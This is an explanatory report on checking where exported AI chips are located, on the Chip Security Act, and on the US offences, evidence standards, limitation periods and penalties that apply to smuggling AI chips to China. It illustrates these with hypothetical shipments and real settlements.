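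Whether a reply within 10 milliseconds is fast enough depends on where the landmark is. It is fast enough for most purposes if the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, because the nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 1,900 km away, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a landmark in Bangkok would not rule out Yunnan, whose southern tip is only a little over 800 km away. The chip would have to reply within about 5 milliseconds to do that. Taipei is under 200 km from the mainland coast, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within about one millisecond to rule out the mainland. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each of them.

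Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen can therefore look farther from Kuala Lumpur than it is, but not nearer, as long as its key stays inside the chip. This is the method's main advantage over a label or a signed statement.

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because cables do not run in straight lines, networks get busy, and the chip needs time to sign the number. A server in Penang might occasionally take 40 milliseconds to answer, which is consistent with a location in Malaysia, China or Australia. A missing reply is just as ambiguous, because the chip may be in China, in a crate, or in a data centre that keeps its machines offline for security. Authorities can treat this as a reason to visit, but it is not evidence of smuggling by itself.

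A quick reply does not show who is using the chip. A chip can be exactly where the exporter declared it while a Chinese company rents it from abroad, a practice that the November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts in large data centres. Officials need customer records to identify the user. Each reply also covers only one moment, so the landmark has to repeat the measurement to detect a later move.

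In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that the company's location monitoring is voluntary, and a smuggler has no reason to sign up.

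### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would make some form of checking after delivery compulsory. The original version would have required, within 180 days, that every controlled AI chip have a means of location verification before it left the country. Congress has since loosened the bill considerably.

Supporters of the Act argue that current checks are failing. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the Act, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from Sen. Banks's office, reported that the Act would join the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

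On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) agreed by House and Senate negotiators. It contains the Chip Security Act, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to consider it before votes in both chambers, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports.

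The most detailed version from the House debate, Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips and servers. Negotiators may have changed the amendment's details between June and December.

Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The amendment accepts any of these:

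- periodic audits or inventories at the site that the government approved
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable
- signals to a trusted landmark server, as described above, with secure software
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A data centre in Malaysia under a new owner might have to respond to a landmark server every day, while Microsoft might only have to sign a statement that it still has its chips. That would save effort where the risk is low. Because a signed statement can be false like any other declaration, the amendment accepts one from an American company only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

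Commerce would first have to study the options and their costs, and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then have to propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the final rules would be due in December 2027. The Secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Malaysia's trade minister wanted a similar list from Washington, but Huizenga's bill does not require the Secretary to keep the record or share it.

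The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which would stop it working outside a set area; or location features that need physical changes to the hardware. The rules would exclude chips inside the United States and products not designed or marketed for data centres. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they burdened American companies too heavily and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and figures to justify the waiver.

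The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would seem not to cover a server that is already in Malaysia and stays with the same user. The manufacturer could still add the software in an update.

### Disputes over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster is the only source for this account, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

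The two statements can both be true. Nvidia may well be able to write software that responds to signals from a landmark, but it may not yet have been tested on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to defeat it. The objection also applies only to part of the bill, because site audits and signed statements are old methods that Commerce could use instead if it found the signals unworkable.

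Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is imperfect because the Clipper chip gave officials access to private conversations, while a landmark needs only a signature and a time. The Washington Examiner piece argues that delay-based checks can confirm a location without sending other data. Still, attackers could look for flaws in the software that answers the landmark, which would run on some of the most valuable computers in the world.

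Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act requires too little. The paper objects to the word "periodic" in the passage on audits. A customer that can predict a visit can move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. Rehman has no legal training, and the word "periodic" does not forbid surprise audits. Commerce could require them in its rules, but the Act does not make it do so. After the alleged events at the warehouse, it is hard to see why Congress would leave this open.

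Rehman also dislikes the deadlines. The 2025 bill required the first mechanisms within 180 days, and the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year. Stronger ones could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them.

The wording softened again between March and June. The committee's version required a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's requires one only as far as it agrees with Commerce's recommendations. Under the committee's version, the final rule also had to require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in an allowed place, but under Huizenga's the rule "may include" that duty. If the rule omits it, a company could lose contact with a thousand chips and BIS might not find out until the next audit.

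Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and a system would verify that licence before the chip could connect.

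## Which acts US law punishes, and what must be proved

Suppose an officer visits the Malaysian data centre and the server with eight H200s is not there. Before BIS can fine anyone or a court can imprison them, the government has to prove that they broke a particular law. For many of the possible offences, it also has to prove what they knew or intended.

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which makes it unlawful to violate the EAR, a licence or a BIS order. *§ 4819. Penalties* in the U.S. Code lists the unlawful acts, and BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the EAR, lists almost the same ones. BIS can impose a civil penalty for any of these acts, and the Justice Department can also prosecute if the person acted wilfully. General criminal laws on false statements, smuggling and conspiracy often cover the same conduct.

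| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct, EAR 764.2(a) | Exporting, re-exporting or transferring goods without a required licence | None, unless the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge | More likely than not |
| Causing or aiding, EAR 764.2(b) | Causing, helping or permitting someone else's violation | None stated | More likely than not |
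| Acting with knowledge, EAR 764.2(e) | Buying, selling, storing, moving, financing or servicing goods connected with a violation | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | More likely than not |
| Misrepresentation and concealment, EAR 764.2(g) | Making a false or misleading statement, or hiding a material fact, in connection with an export or investigation | None stated for a false statement | More likely than not |
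| Evasion, EAR 764.2(h) | Any action meant to get round the rules | Intent to evade | More likely than not |
| Criminal violation of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4819(b) | Any of the acts above | Wilfulness | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| False export filing, 13 U.S.C. 305 | Putting false information in an export filing, or failing to file | Knowledge for the crime, none stated for a separate civil fine | Beyond reasonable doubt for the crime |
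| False statement, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its decision | Knowing and wilful | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Smuggling, 18 U.S.C. 554 | Sending goods out of the United States illegally, or handling them beforehand | Fraud or knowledge | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. 371 | Agreeing to commit a federal offence or defraud the government, followed by a step towards it | Intent to achieve the shared aim | Beyond reasonable doubt |

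The government currently has five years to start any of these cases.

### Why a company can owe a penalty without intent

ECRA's criminal clause applies to a person who "willfully" commits an unlawful act. The civil clause allows a penalty "for each violation" and does not mention the person's state of mind. A company that exports a controlled server without a licence can therefore owe a civil penalty even if everyone there believed it did not need one. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this reading of an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

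A practical argument for the rule is that the exporter has the engineering data and the customer's emails, while BIS usually sees only a few lines in a filing. If BIS had to prove intent every time, a company that never checked its exports would be safer from penalties than one that checked and wrote down its doubts. The rule is harsh on a company that took care and still made a mistake, though BIS can take that care into account when it sets the penalty.

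Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over exports of chip-making machines to SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. It had first shipped the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing. According to *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026), the company's trade staff thought the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, so that they no longer counted as American. BIS replied that this test belongs to customs law and appears nowhere in the EAR. Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, undervalued the American parts in some products it re-exported from Sweden to China, and so wrongly concluded that the EAR did not cover them. It agreed to pay $1 million for this and other violations.

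Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The Supreme Court explained the usual meaning of "wilfully" in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), about a man who obtained pistols through straw buyers and resold them without a dealer's licence. The government had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the particular licensing law. Lower courts have applied much the same test to export offences. A prosecutor therefore has to show that an exporter knew the shipment was illegal, but not that the exporter had heard of ECCN 3A090.

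Civil penalties also require less proof than criminal convictions. ECRA lets a company contest a civil penalty at a hearing before the agency, under procedures in BIS's *Part 766*. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an agency in this type of hearing must show that its version is more likely than not to be true. A criminal jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. BIS can therefore win a civil case on evidence that would lead a jury to acquit.

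### The export control violations

To prove an unlicensed export, BIS must show that the EAR covered the goods, that the shipment needed a licence, and that the company sent them without one. Whether a shipment needed a licence sometimes depends on what the company knew. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the exporter does not know this, that part of the rule does not require a licence, so there is no violation even in a civil case.

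A person can cause a violation without exporting anything. In January 2026, the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million after BIS alleged that its Shanghai subsidiary had caused the transfer of more than 800 items to SMIC's Beijing company. The items were already in China and included ordinary flowmeters that BIS does not list individually, but Edwards points out that they still needed a licence because of the recipient. Similarly, a distributor that lies to a manufacturer about the end user can cause the manufacturer to export without a licence.

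The ban on acting with knowledge of a violation covers violations that have already happened. If an engineer repairs an H200 server in Shenzhen, knowing that someone smuggled it there two years earlier, the repair is itself a violation. The ban also covers forwarding or financing such goods.

Misrepresentation includes statements that reach the government "indirectly through any other person". The distributor gives its end-user statement only to the manufacturer, but a false statement can still be a violation because the manufacturer relies on it to export the server. Under the EAR, every such statement remains in effect after it is made. If the Malaysian data centre pulls out a month after the distributor signs, the distributor must tell BIS in writing as soon as it has information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to the change.

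Of these five civil violations, only evasion always requires intent. Someone who sets up a company purely to hide a Chinese parent company from BIS may have committed evasion before any chips leave the factory.

### False filings, smuggling and conspiracy

An exporter that knowingly puts false information in the Electronic Export Information commits a separate crime under the law on trade statistics. The licence authority code matters most here. Under BIS's published definitions, entering "NLR" certifies that no licence is required, so an exporter that enters it for a controlled server has made a false statement even if the description and value are correct.

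The general law on false statements covers lies to any federal agency, such as a false answer to a BIS officer during an end-use check. The lie must be material, meaning it could influence the agency's decision. A misspelt street name usually could not, but a false end user could, because BIS bases licence decisions partly on who will use the goods. The lie must also be told "wilfully", and the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that this requires the speaker to have known that the statement was unlawful.

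Smuggling requires that someone exported the goods from the United States, tried to, or handled them before export. If a server goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, prosecutors cannot charge smuggling, and there is usually no US export filing that could be false. ECRA still applies because the EAR cover the goods wherever they are. The place of assembly can therefore determine how many charges prosecutors can bring.

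To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that at least two people agreed to commit a crime and that one of them took a step towards it, such as placing an order. The charge is useful because they do not have to prove that the planned crime succeeded. One form of the offence is an agreement to defraud the United States, which includes using deceit to obstruct an agency's work, even if the government loses no money. ECRA has its own ban on conspiracy.

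The charges against the three people accused of diverting Super Micro servers use all of these forms. According to the Justice Department, the defendants and executives of the Southeast Asian buyer prepared false records naming that company as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. Nobody had a licence to send the servers to China. Prosecutors charged each defendant with conspiring to violate ECRA, conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States, but have not proved the charges.

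### When warning signs become knowledge

Under the EAR, a person knows something if they are certain or practically certain of it, or if they are aware of a "high probability" that it is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning more. The high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and matches the one in US foreign bribery law, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. In bribery cases, it helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay an agent and don't ask where the money goes.

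The definition also applies to the phrase "reason to know", although that phrase sounds like a test of what a sensible person would have realised. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition, but the current text does not contain one. A seller that carelessly misses a suspicious address therefore does not "know" that the buyer is a front, but one that notices the address and decides not to ask about it may well know.

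BIS guidance lets a seller rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own filings if nothing looks suspicious. A seller that still has concerns after asking about a warning sign should drop the sale or give BIS the facts. If it goes ahead without a good explanation for the warning sign, it risks a finding that it had knowledge. A seller cannot protect itself by telling sales staff not to discuss the end user with customers, and what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

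Suppose the distributor's customer gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination and declines installation, though the customer has never run such servers. The manufacturer's compliance officer asks the sales manager to find out why. The manager replies by email that the quarter ends on Friday and approves the order. The address and the refusal of installation only suggest diversion, but the email is evidence that the manager saw the signs and chose not to look into them.

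One warning sign seldom makes diversion highly probable. In the earlier screening example, only about 4% of flagged shipments were false. If the signs were independent, a second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 67%, and a third to about 99%. The EAR do not set a percentage, but the calculation helps explain why a single sign creates a duty to ask, while several unexplained ones can amount to knowledge.

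BIS relied on this part of the definition in the Cadence case. In *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, Carlson (2025) says the BIS settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including awareness of a high probability, and calls this an escalation. The settlement was part of a $140 million resolution that also included a guilty plea. Companies may fear that BIS will judge them in hindsight, since a new customer with a strange address looks much more suspicious once its servers have turned up in China. Their best protection is a record, made before the sale, of what they asked and what the customer answered.

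Knowing the facts does not by itself prove wilfulness. A seller can know that a server is going to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia and still believe that the sale is lawful. Criminal courts also require more proof of deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that criminal courts have since followed, the Supreme Court required that the defendant both believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

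### A server described as computer parts

Suppose the Californian manufacturer ships the server in December 2026. The export filing describes it as "computer parts" and gives the code NLR. The end-user statement names the Malaysian data centre, but the distributor in Singapore has already agreed to sell the server to a company in Shenzhen. Nobody has applied for a licence, although even a genuine sale to the Malaysian company would have needed one.

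| Fact | Offences it can support | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| "Computer parts" and NLR in the filing | Civil misrepresentation, false export filing, false statement | The manufacturer misclassified the server honestly |
| False end user | Civil misrepresentation, causing a violation, evasion, conspiracy | The person who gave the name believed it, or the plan changed later |
| No licence | Civil unlicensed export, criminal violation of ECRA, smuggling | The exporter believed that no licence was necessary |

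An engineer at the manufacturer might honestly misclassify a server by copying the ECCN from an older one whose chips were below the control threshold, and the shipping department would then enter NLR. BIS can still seek a civil penalty for the unlicensed export, and probably another for the false filing. Prosecutors have no case against the engineer, who did not know that the code was wrong or that the export was illegal.

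The other facts make an honest mistake less believable. An engineer who picks the wrong ECCN would still call the machine a server. A company might leave a crate unmarked so that thieves don't notice it, but that is no reason to give customs a vague description. Investigators would also check whether the manufacturer had classified the same model correctly for other customers. If it had, and the only wrong filing was for the order with the false end user, a jury might well conclude that the error was deliberate.

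An honest error can also lead to later violations. Suppose the engineer finds the mistake in March and a manager decides to say nothing. The manufacturer then breaks its duty to correct its statement, and if it keeps servicing the server, it acts with knowledge of a violation. The original export is still not wilful, because nobody knew about the mistake in December.

The manufacturer has a stronger defence on the question of the end user. If there were no warning signs, BIS guidance allowed it to repeat the distributor's statement. That does not excuse the missing licence, because the sale as declared also required one.

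The distributor cannot blame the manufacturer's engineer. If its emails show that it agreed to the Shenzhen sale before it signed the end-user statement, it made a false statement, and BIS can argue that it also caused the unlicensed export. Prosecutors could use the emails as evidence of wilfulness, since a distributor that thought the sale was legal would have had little reason to name someone else as the end user. If the Shenzhen buyer appeared only after the server had left California, the original statement was true, but the distributor then had to correct the statement and needed a licence to re-export the server to China.

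Whether there was a conspiracy depends on who else knew. If the distributor deceived everyone at the manufacturer, it did not conspire with them, though it may have conspired with the buyer in Shenzhen. If the sales manager knew about the Shenzhen sale and helped hide it, prosecutors could charge the manager as well.

Doubt about the law is a stronger defence to a criminal charge when the exporter's papers are truthful. If BIS is right that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence even before its May 2026 guidance, it could seek civil penalties for earlier unlicensed sales. But to convict an exporter that named the real buyer and followed its lawyers' advice, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew the sale was illegal, which would be very hard.

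### The five-year limit

ECRA has no limitation period, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both civil penalties and crimes. In civil cases the time runs from the violation, even if BIS discovers it much later. The Supreme Court set this rule for civil penalties in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a case about concealed fraud. For a conspiracy, the time normally runs from the last step a member took to carry it out, so a long-running scheme can be prosecuted years after it began.

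The first AI chip controls date from October 2022, so BIS's time to bring civil cases over the earliest possible violations will start to run out in October 2027. BIS will have until spring 2030 to bring a civil case over the servers that allegedly went to China in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors can sometimes get more time to bring charges. A court can suspend the time limit for up to three years while the United States waits for evidence from a foreign government, such as records in Malaysia or Singapore. An indictment meets the deadline even if the defendant is still at large, and the limit does not apply to people who flee from justice. If a company reports its own violations and needs more time to finish its report, BIS can require it to agree to suspend the limit in return.

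In 2024, Congress doubled the statute of limitations for many sanctions violations to ten years but left it at five for export control violations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Doubles Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations*, 2024). A BIS official said in March 2025 that the agency had held "some discussions" about a longer period, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Had Discussions About Increasing Statute of Limitations for Export Violations* (2025).

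Members of Congress have since proposed a ten-year statute of limitations for ECRA violations in a House bill, *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Export Control Violations* (U.S. Congress), and a Senate bill, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June 2026 Representative Mackenzie of Pennsylvania offered the same change as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill when the Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on 8 December, so the limit was still five years. The proposals would amend only ECRA, so prosecutors would still have five years to charge smuggling or false statements.

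A longer limit also could not cover crimes whose current limit has already run out. The Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that a legislature cannot revive such prosecutions. Congress can still extend the limit for every criminal violation of the AI chip controls if it acts before October 2027.

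## How US penalties are set

A criminal court can imprison people who wilfully ship AI chips without a licence, and fine them or their company. In a civil case, BIS can fine the company and cut it off from American goods, which is sometimes worse than the fine.

### Why sentences fall below the maximum

The table gives the maximum penalty for each count. The ECRA figures appear in *Penalties*, a summary on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website.

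| Offence | Longest prison term | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal violation of ECRA, including a conspiracy to commit one | 20 years | $1 million |
| Smuggling, 18 U.S.C. 554 | 10 years | $250,000, or $500,000 for a company |
| False statement, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | 5 years | $250,000, or $500,000 for a company |
| Conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. 371 | 5 years | $250,000, or $500,000 for a company |
| False export filing, 13 U.S.C. 305 | 5 years | $10,000 in the statute itself, more under the general law on fines |

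A court can exceed these fines in a large case, because federal law also allows a fine of twice what anyone gained from the crime. Prison terms for several counts can run one after another. The three people accused of diverting Super Micro servers each face one charge of conspiring to violate ECRA and two ordinary conspiracy charges, so the theoretical maximum is 30 years each.

Judges rarely impose sentences near such totals. They start from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which give each crime a level, adjust it for the facts of the case and convert the result into a range of months. Judges must calculate this range, but since *United States v. Booker* (2005) they have been free to depart from it.

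The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2013 Guidelines Manual* (2013) sets two starting offence levels for evading export controls. The level is 26 if the defendant evaded national-security controls or controls on weapons of mass destruction, and 14 for most other export offences. For a first offender, level 26 means 63 to 78 months in prison and level 14 means 15 to 21 months. A guilty plea normally takes three levels off the higher figure, and a clean record often takes off two more. Both reductions together bring it to level 21, or 37 to 46 months. The maximum sentence for the crime is 20 years.

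AI chip defendants can argue for the lower starting point. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Shih* (2024), a defendant convicted over the export of microwave chips asked for level 14. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the parties had agreed that the export guideline applied, but not on the level. The court kept level 26, partly because BIS listed national security among its reasons for controlling those chips. For chips under 3A090, the control list instead gives regional stability and anti-terrorism as the formal reasons. Prosecutors can answer that BIS has said since October 2022 that it wants to keep this computing power from foreign militaries, which is clearly a national-security purpose.

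Neither starting level depends on how much the defendant exported, whereas the fraud guideline adds levels as the loss grows. The commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2001 Federal Sentencing Guideline Manual* (2001) allowed judges to consider the volume of trade, the threat to security, the planning and any repetition when choosing a sentence within the range, which is only 15 months wide at level 26.

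The guidelines used to name grounds for a "departure", a sentence outside the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission abolished departures in November 2025 (*2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary*, 2026). Judges can still go above or below the range under the general sentencing statute, so a billion-dollar scheme could bring a sentence much longer than the range.

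A plea bargain can also lower the maximum. If prosecutors accept a guilty plea to ordinary conspiracy alone, the judge cannot impose more than 60 months, which is below the level 26 range.

### The civil maximum

ECRA sets the highest civil penalty for each violation:

maximum = the larger of $374,474 and 2 × the value of the transaction

The fixed sum of $374,474 dates from January 2025. It normally rises with inflation every January, but there was no increase in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped publication of the October 2025 price index needed to calculate it, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still listed the same figure in August 2026.

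Twice the transaction's value exceeds the fixed sum for any transaction above $187,237. For a single $270,000 server with eight H200s, the maximum penalty is about $540,000. The fixed sum matters mainly for cheap goods and for false statements that BIS cannot tie to a sale.

Applied Materials exported about $126 million of goods without the required licences, so its maximum penalty was about $252 million, twice that value. For a hypothetical $12.2 million shipment of about 45 AI servers, the maximum would be $24.4 million.

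That is the limit for one violation, and a shipment can involve several. In an example from BIS's penalty guidelines, an exporter gives a product the wrong ECCN, ships it without a licence and states in the filing that it needs none. That makes one unlicensed export and two false statements. For the $12.2 million shipment, three violations would in theory allow a penalty of up to $73.2 million. But in a settlement, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. It can charge the others if the company refuses to settle.

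BIS normally takes a transaction's value from invoices, customs filings and similar documents. If it cannot establish the value that way, it may use the market price of the goods or the company's benefit from the transaction. This should make it harder for an exporter to reduce the maximum penalty with a false invoice. For leased goods, the value is generally that of the lease.

The law on trade statistics sets a separate civil fine of at most $17,412 for a false export filing. BIS can impose much heavier penalties on an exporter of AI servers.

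Congress is considering the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, which would raise the fixed sum in the ECRA maximum from the original $300,000 to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The maximum for the hypothetical shipment would then be $48.8 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Like other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

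### How BIS arrives at a figure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settles many of its cases, and it publishes its method for setting the penalty in *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*. The method does not bind BIS if a case goes to a hearing, where penalties are usually higher.

BIS first decides whether the violation deserves a fine. It can close a weak or trivial case without action, or send a warning letter about a minor one. If the violation was more serious but did no great harm to national security, BIS can require training and better compliance instead of a fine. It can also refer a case to the Justice Department and still seek its own penalty.

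If BIS seeks a fine, the director of its enforcement office decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the export harmed the aims of the controls. A company can be reckless without intending to break the law, such as by ignoring obvious warning signs.

BIS then asks whether the company itself reported the violation. The answers to these two questions determine the range for the base amount, shown here for the $12.2 million shipment.

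| | Company disclosed the violation | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $6.1 million | Up to the transaction value: $12.2 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $12.2 million | Up to the legal maximum: $24.4 million |

A company that deliberately breaks the rules and then confesses can face the same base penalty as one that makes an honest mistake and doesn't report it.

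In the last step, BIS adjusts the base amount for the circumstances, up to the legal maximum. Concealment, a pattern of violations, an earlier warning and the involvement of senior managers each raise the penalty. A company can lower it by stopping the exports at once, finding out how they happened and giving investigators more help than they would normally expect. The quality of the company's compliance programme can also raise or lower the penalty.

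The penalty can also be lower if BIS would probably have granted a licence. A seller that forgot to apply for a licence to supply an ordinary Malaysian hospital might use this argument, but it would not help someone who sent chips to a Chinese military laboratory.

BIS does not publish how much each circumstance is worth, so an outsider cannot recalculate a settlement from the facts.

If the engineer in the earlier example copied the wrong ECCN by mistake, BIS would treat the resulting errors as related and would probably not call the case egregious. The distributor deliberately named a false end user, and the chips went where the controls were meant to keep them from going, so BIS could start its penalty calculation from the legal maximum.

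BIS last revised this method in a September 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) that was still in force in late August 2026. The revision tied the base amount more closely to the transaction's value. It also made non-monetary settlements a formal option, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self Disclosures*.

### Whether to report a violation

A company gets the discount for voluntary disclosure only if it comes forward before the government learns of the violation from another source and starts to investigate. The company sends BIS a first notice, reviews its past exports and then submits a full account with documents.

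Suppose the manufacturer discovers an honest mistake over the $12.2 million shipment, and BIS would charge the full base amount in every case. The company would pay $6.1 million if it disclosed the mistake. If it stayed silent, it would pay $12.2 million if BIS found out and nothing otherwise. A company that considered only the fine would therefore disclose if it thought the chance of being found out was above 50%.

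The 2024 revision made it riskier not to report a significant violation, because BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose one as an aggravating factor. If the cover-up led BIS to call the case egregious, the cost of being discovered could rise to $24.4 million. Disclosing would then be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%.

A company can also earn credit by reporting others. If a manufacturer reports that its distributor lied about an end user, and the report leads to a penalty, BIS counts the report as exceptional cooperation in a current or later case against the manufacturer.

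BIS cannot promise a company that it won't be prosecuted, because only the Justice Department can settle a criminal case. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Bosch had cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The payment was half the value of the sales, which is also the highest base penalty for a disclosed violation that is not egregious.

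### Denial orders

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from dealing with them in such transactions. This can harm a company that depends on American technology far more than a fine would. A data-centre operator under a denial order could not buy more Nvidia chips, and its suppliers could not lawfully repair the ones it had.

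In 2017, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled a case over exports to Iran and North Korea, and BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE kept to the terms. In 2018, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and activated the order. ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. To have the order lifted, it agreed to pay $1 billion and to place another $400 million in escrow.

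BIS can also issue a temporary denial order, one of the few sanctions that can stop a smuggling scheme before anyone has proved a case. It can do this without hearing from the company first, but it has to show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. "Imminent" can mean likely as well as soon, so BIS may rely on a company's past conduct even if it does not know when the next shipment will be. The order lasts up to 180 days and BIS can renew it, for up to a year at a time if violations keep happening. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

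After a criminal conviction, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years. Qualifying convictions include those under ECRA and those for smuggling, conspiracy or false statements to the government.

An order that names only a shell company does little to deter its owners, because they can register another. BIS can extend an order to people and companies connected with the original target, but it has to find them first.

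### Lost licences, forfeiture and audits

BIS can suspend or revoke a licence after an apparent violation. Losing a licence matters most to a company partway through a large project. For example, a Malaysian operator that has built a hall for a thousand servers and received only half of them still has to pay for the building and the power connection. Since November 2026, it also cannot lawfully get the rest from another supplier without a new licence.

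Forfeiture means that the government takes property connected with a crime. After an ECRA conviction, a court can order the defendant to forfeit the goods, property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. Suppose a broker buys the servers for $12.2 million and sells them for $13 million. The profit is $800,000, but the broker could have to forfeit the whole $13 million. Forfeiture is therefore harshest relative to profit for defendants with thin margins, provided that the authorities can reach the money or the goods.

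Compulsory audits usually cost a large company much less than the fine. They are a harsher penalty for a company with other violations to hide, because it must look for them and send BIS the results. BIS may also bar a freight forwarder, lawyer or consultant from representing clients before it, which could end a small firm's export business.

### Applied Materials, Cadence and Exyte

Three settlements from 2025 and 2026 show how widely the results can differ.

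| Company | Goods and recipient | Payment | Other terms or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chip-making machines for SMIC | About $252 million, the legal maximum | Suspended denial order, audits, no criminal charges |
| Cadence | Design software for a Chinese military university using an alias | $140 million, including the criminal case | Guilty plea |
| Exyte | Equipment for SMIC's Beijing company | $1.5 million, against a maximum of over $5 million | Credit for voluntary disclosure |

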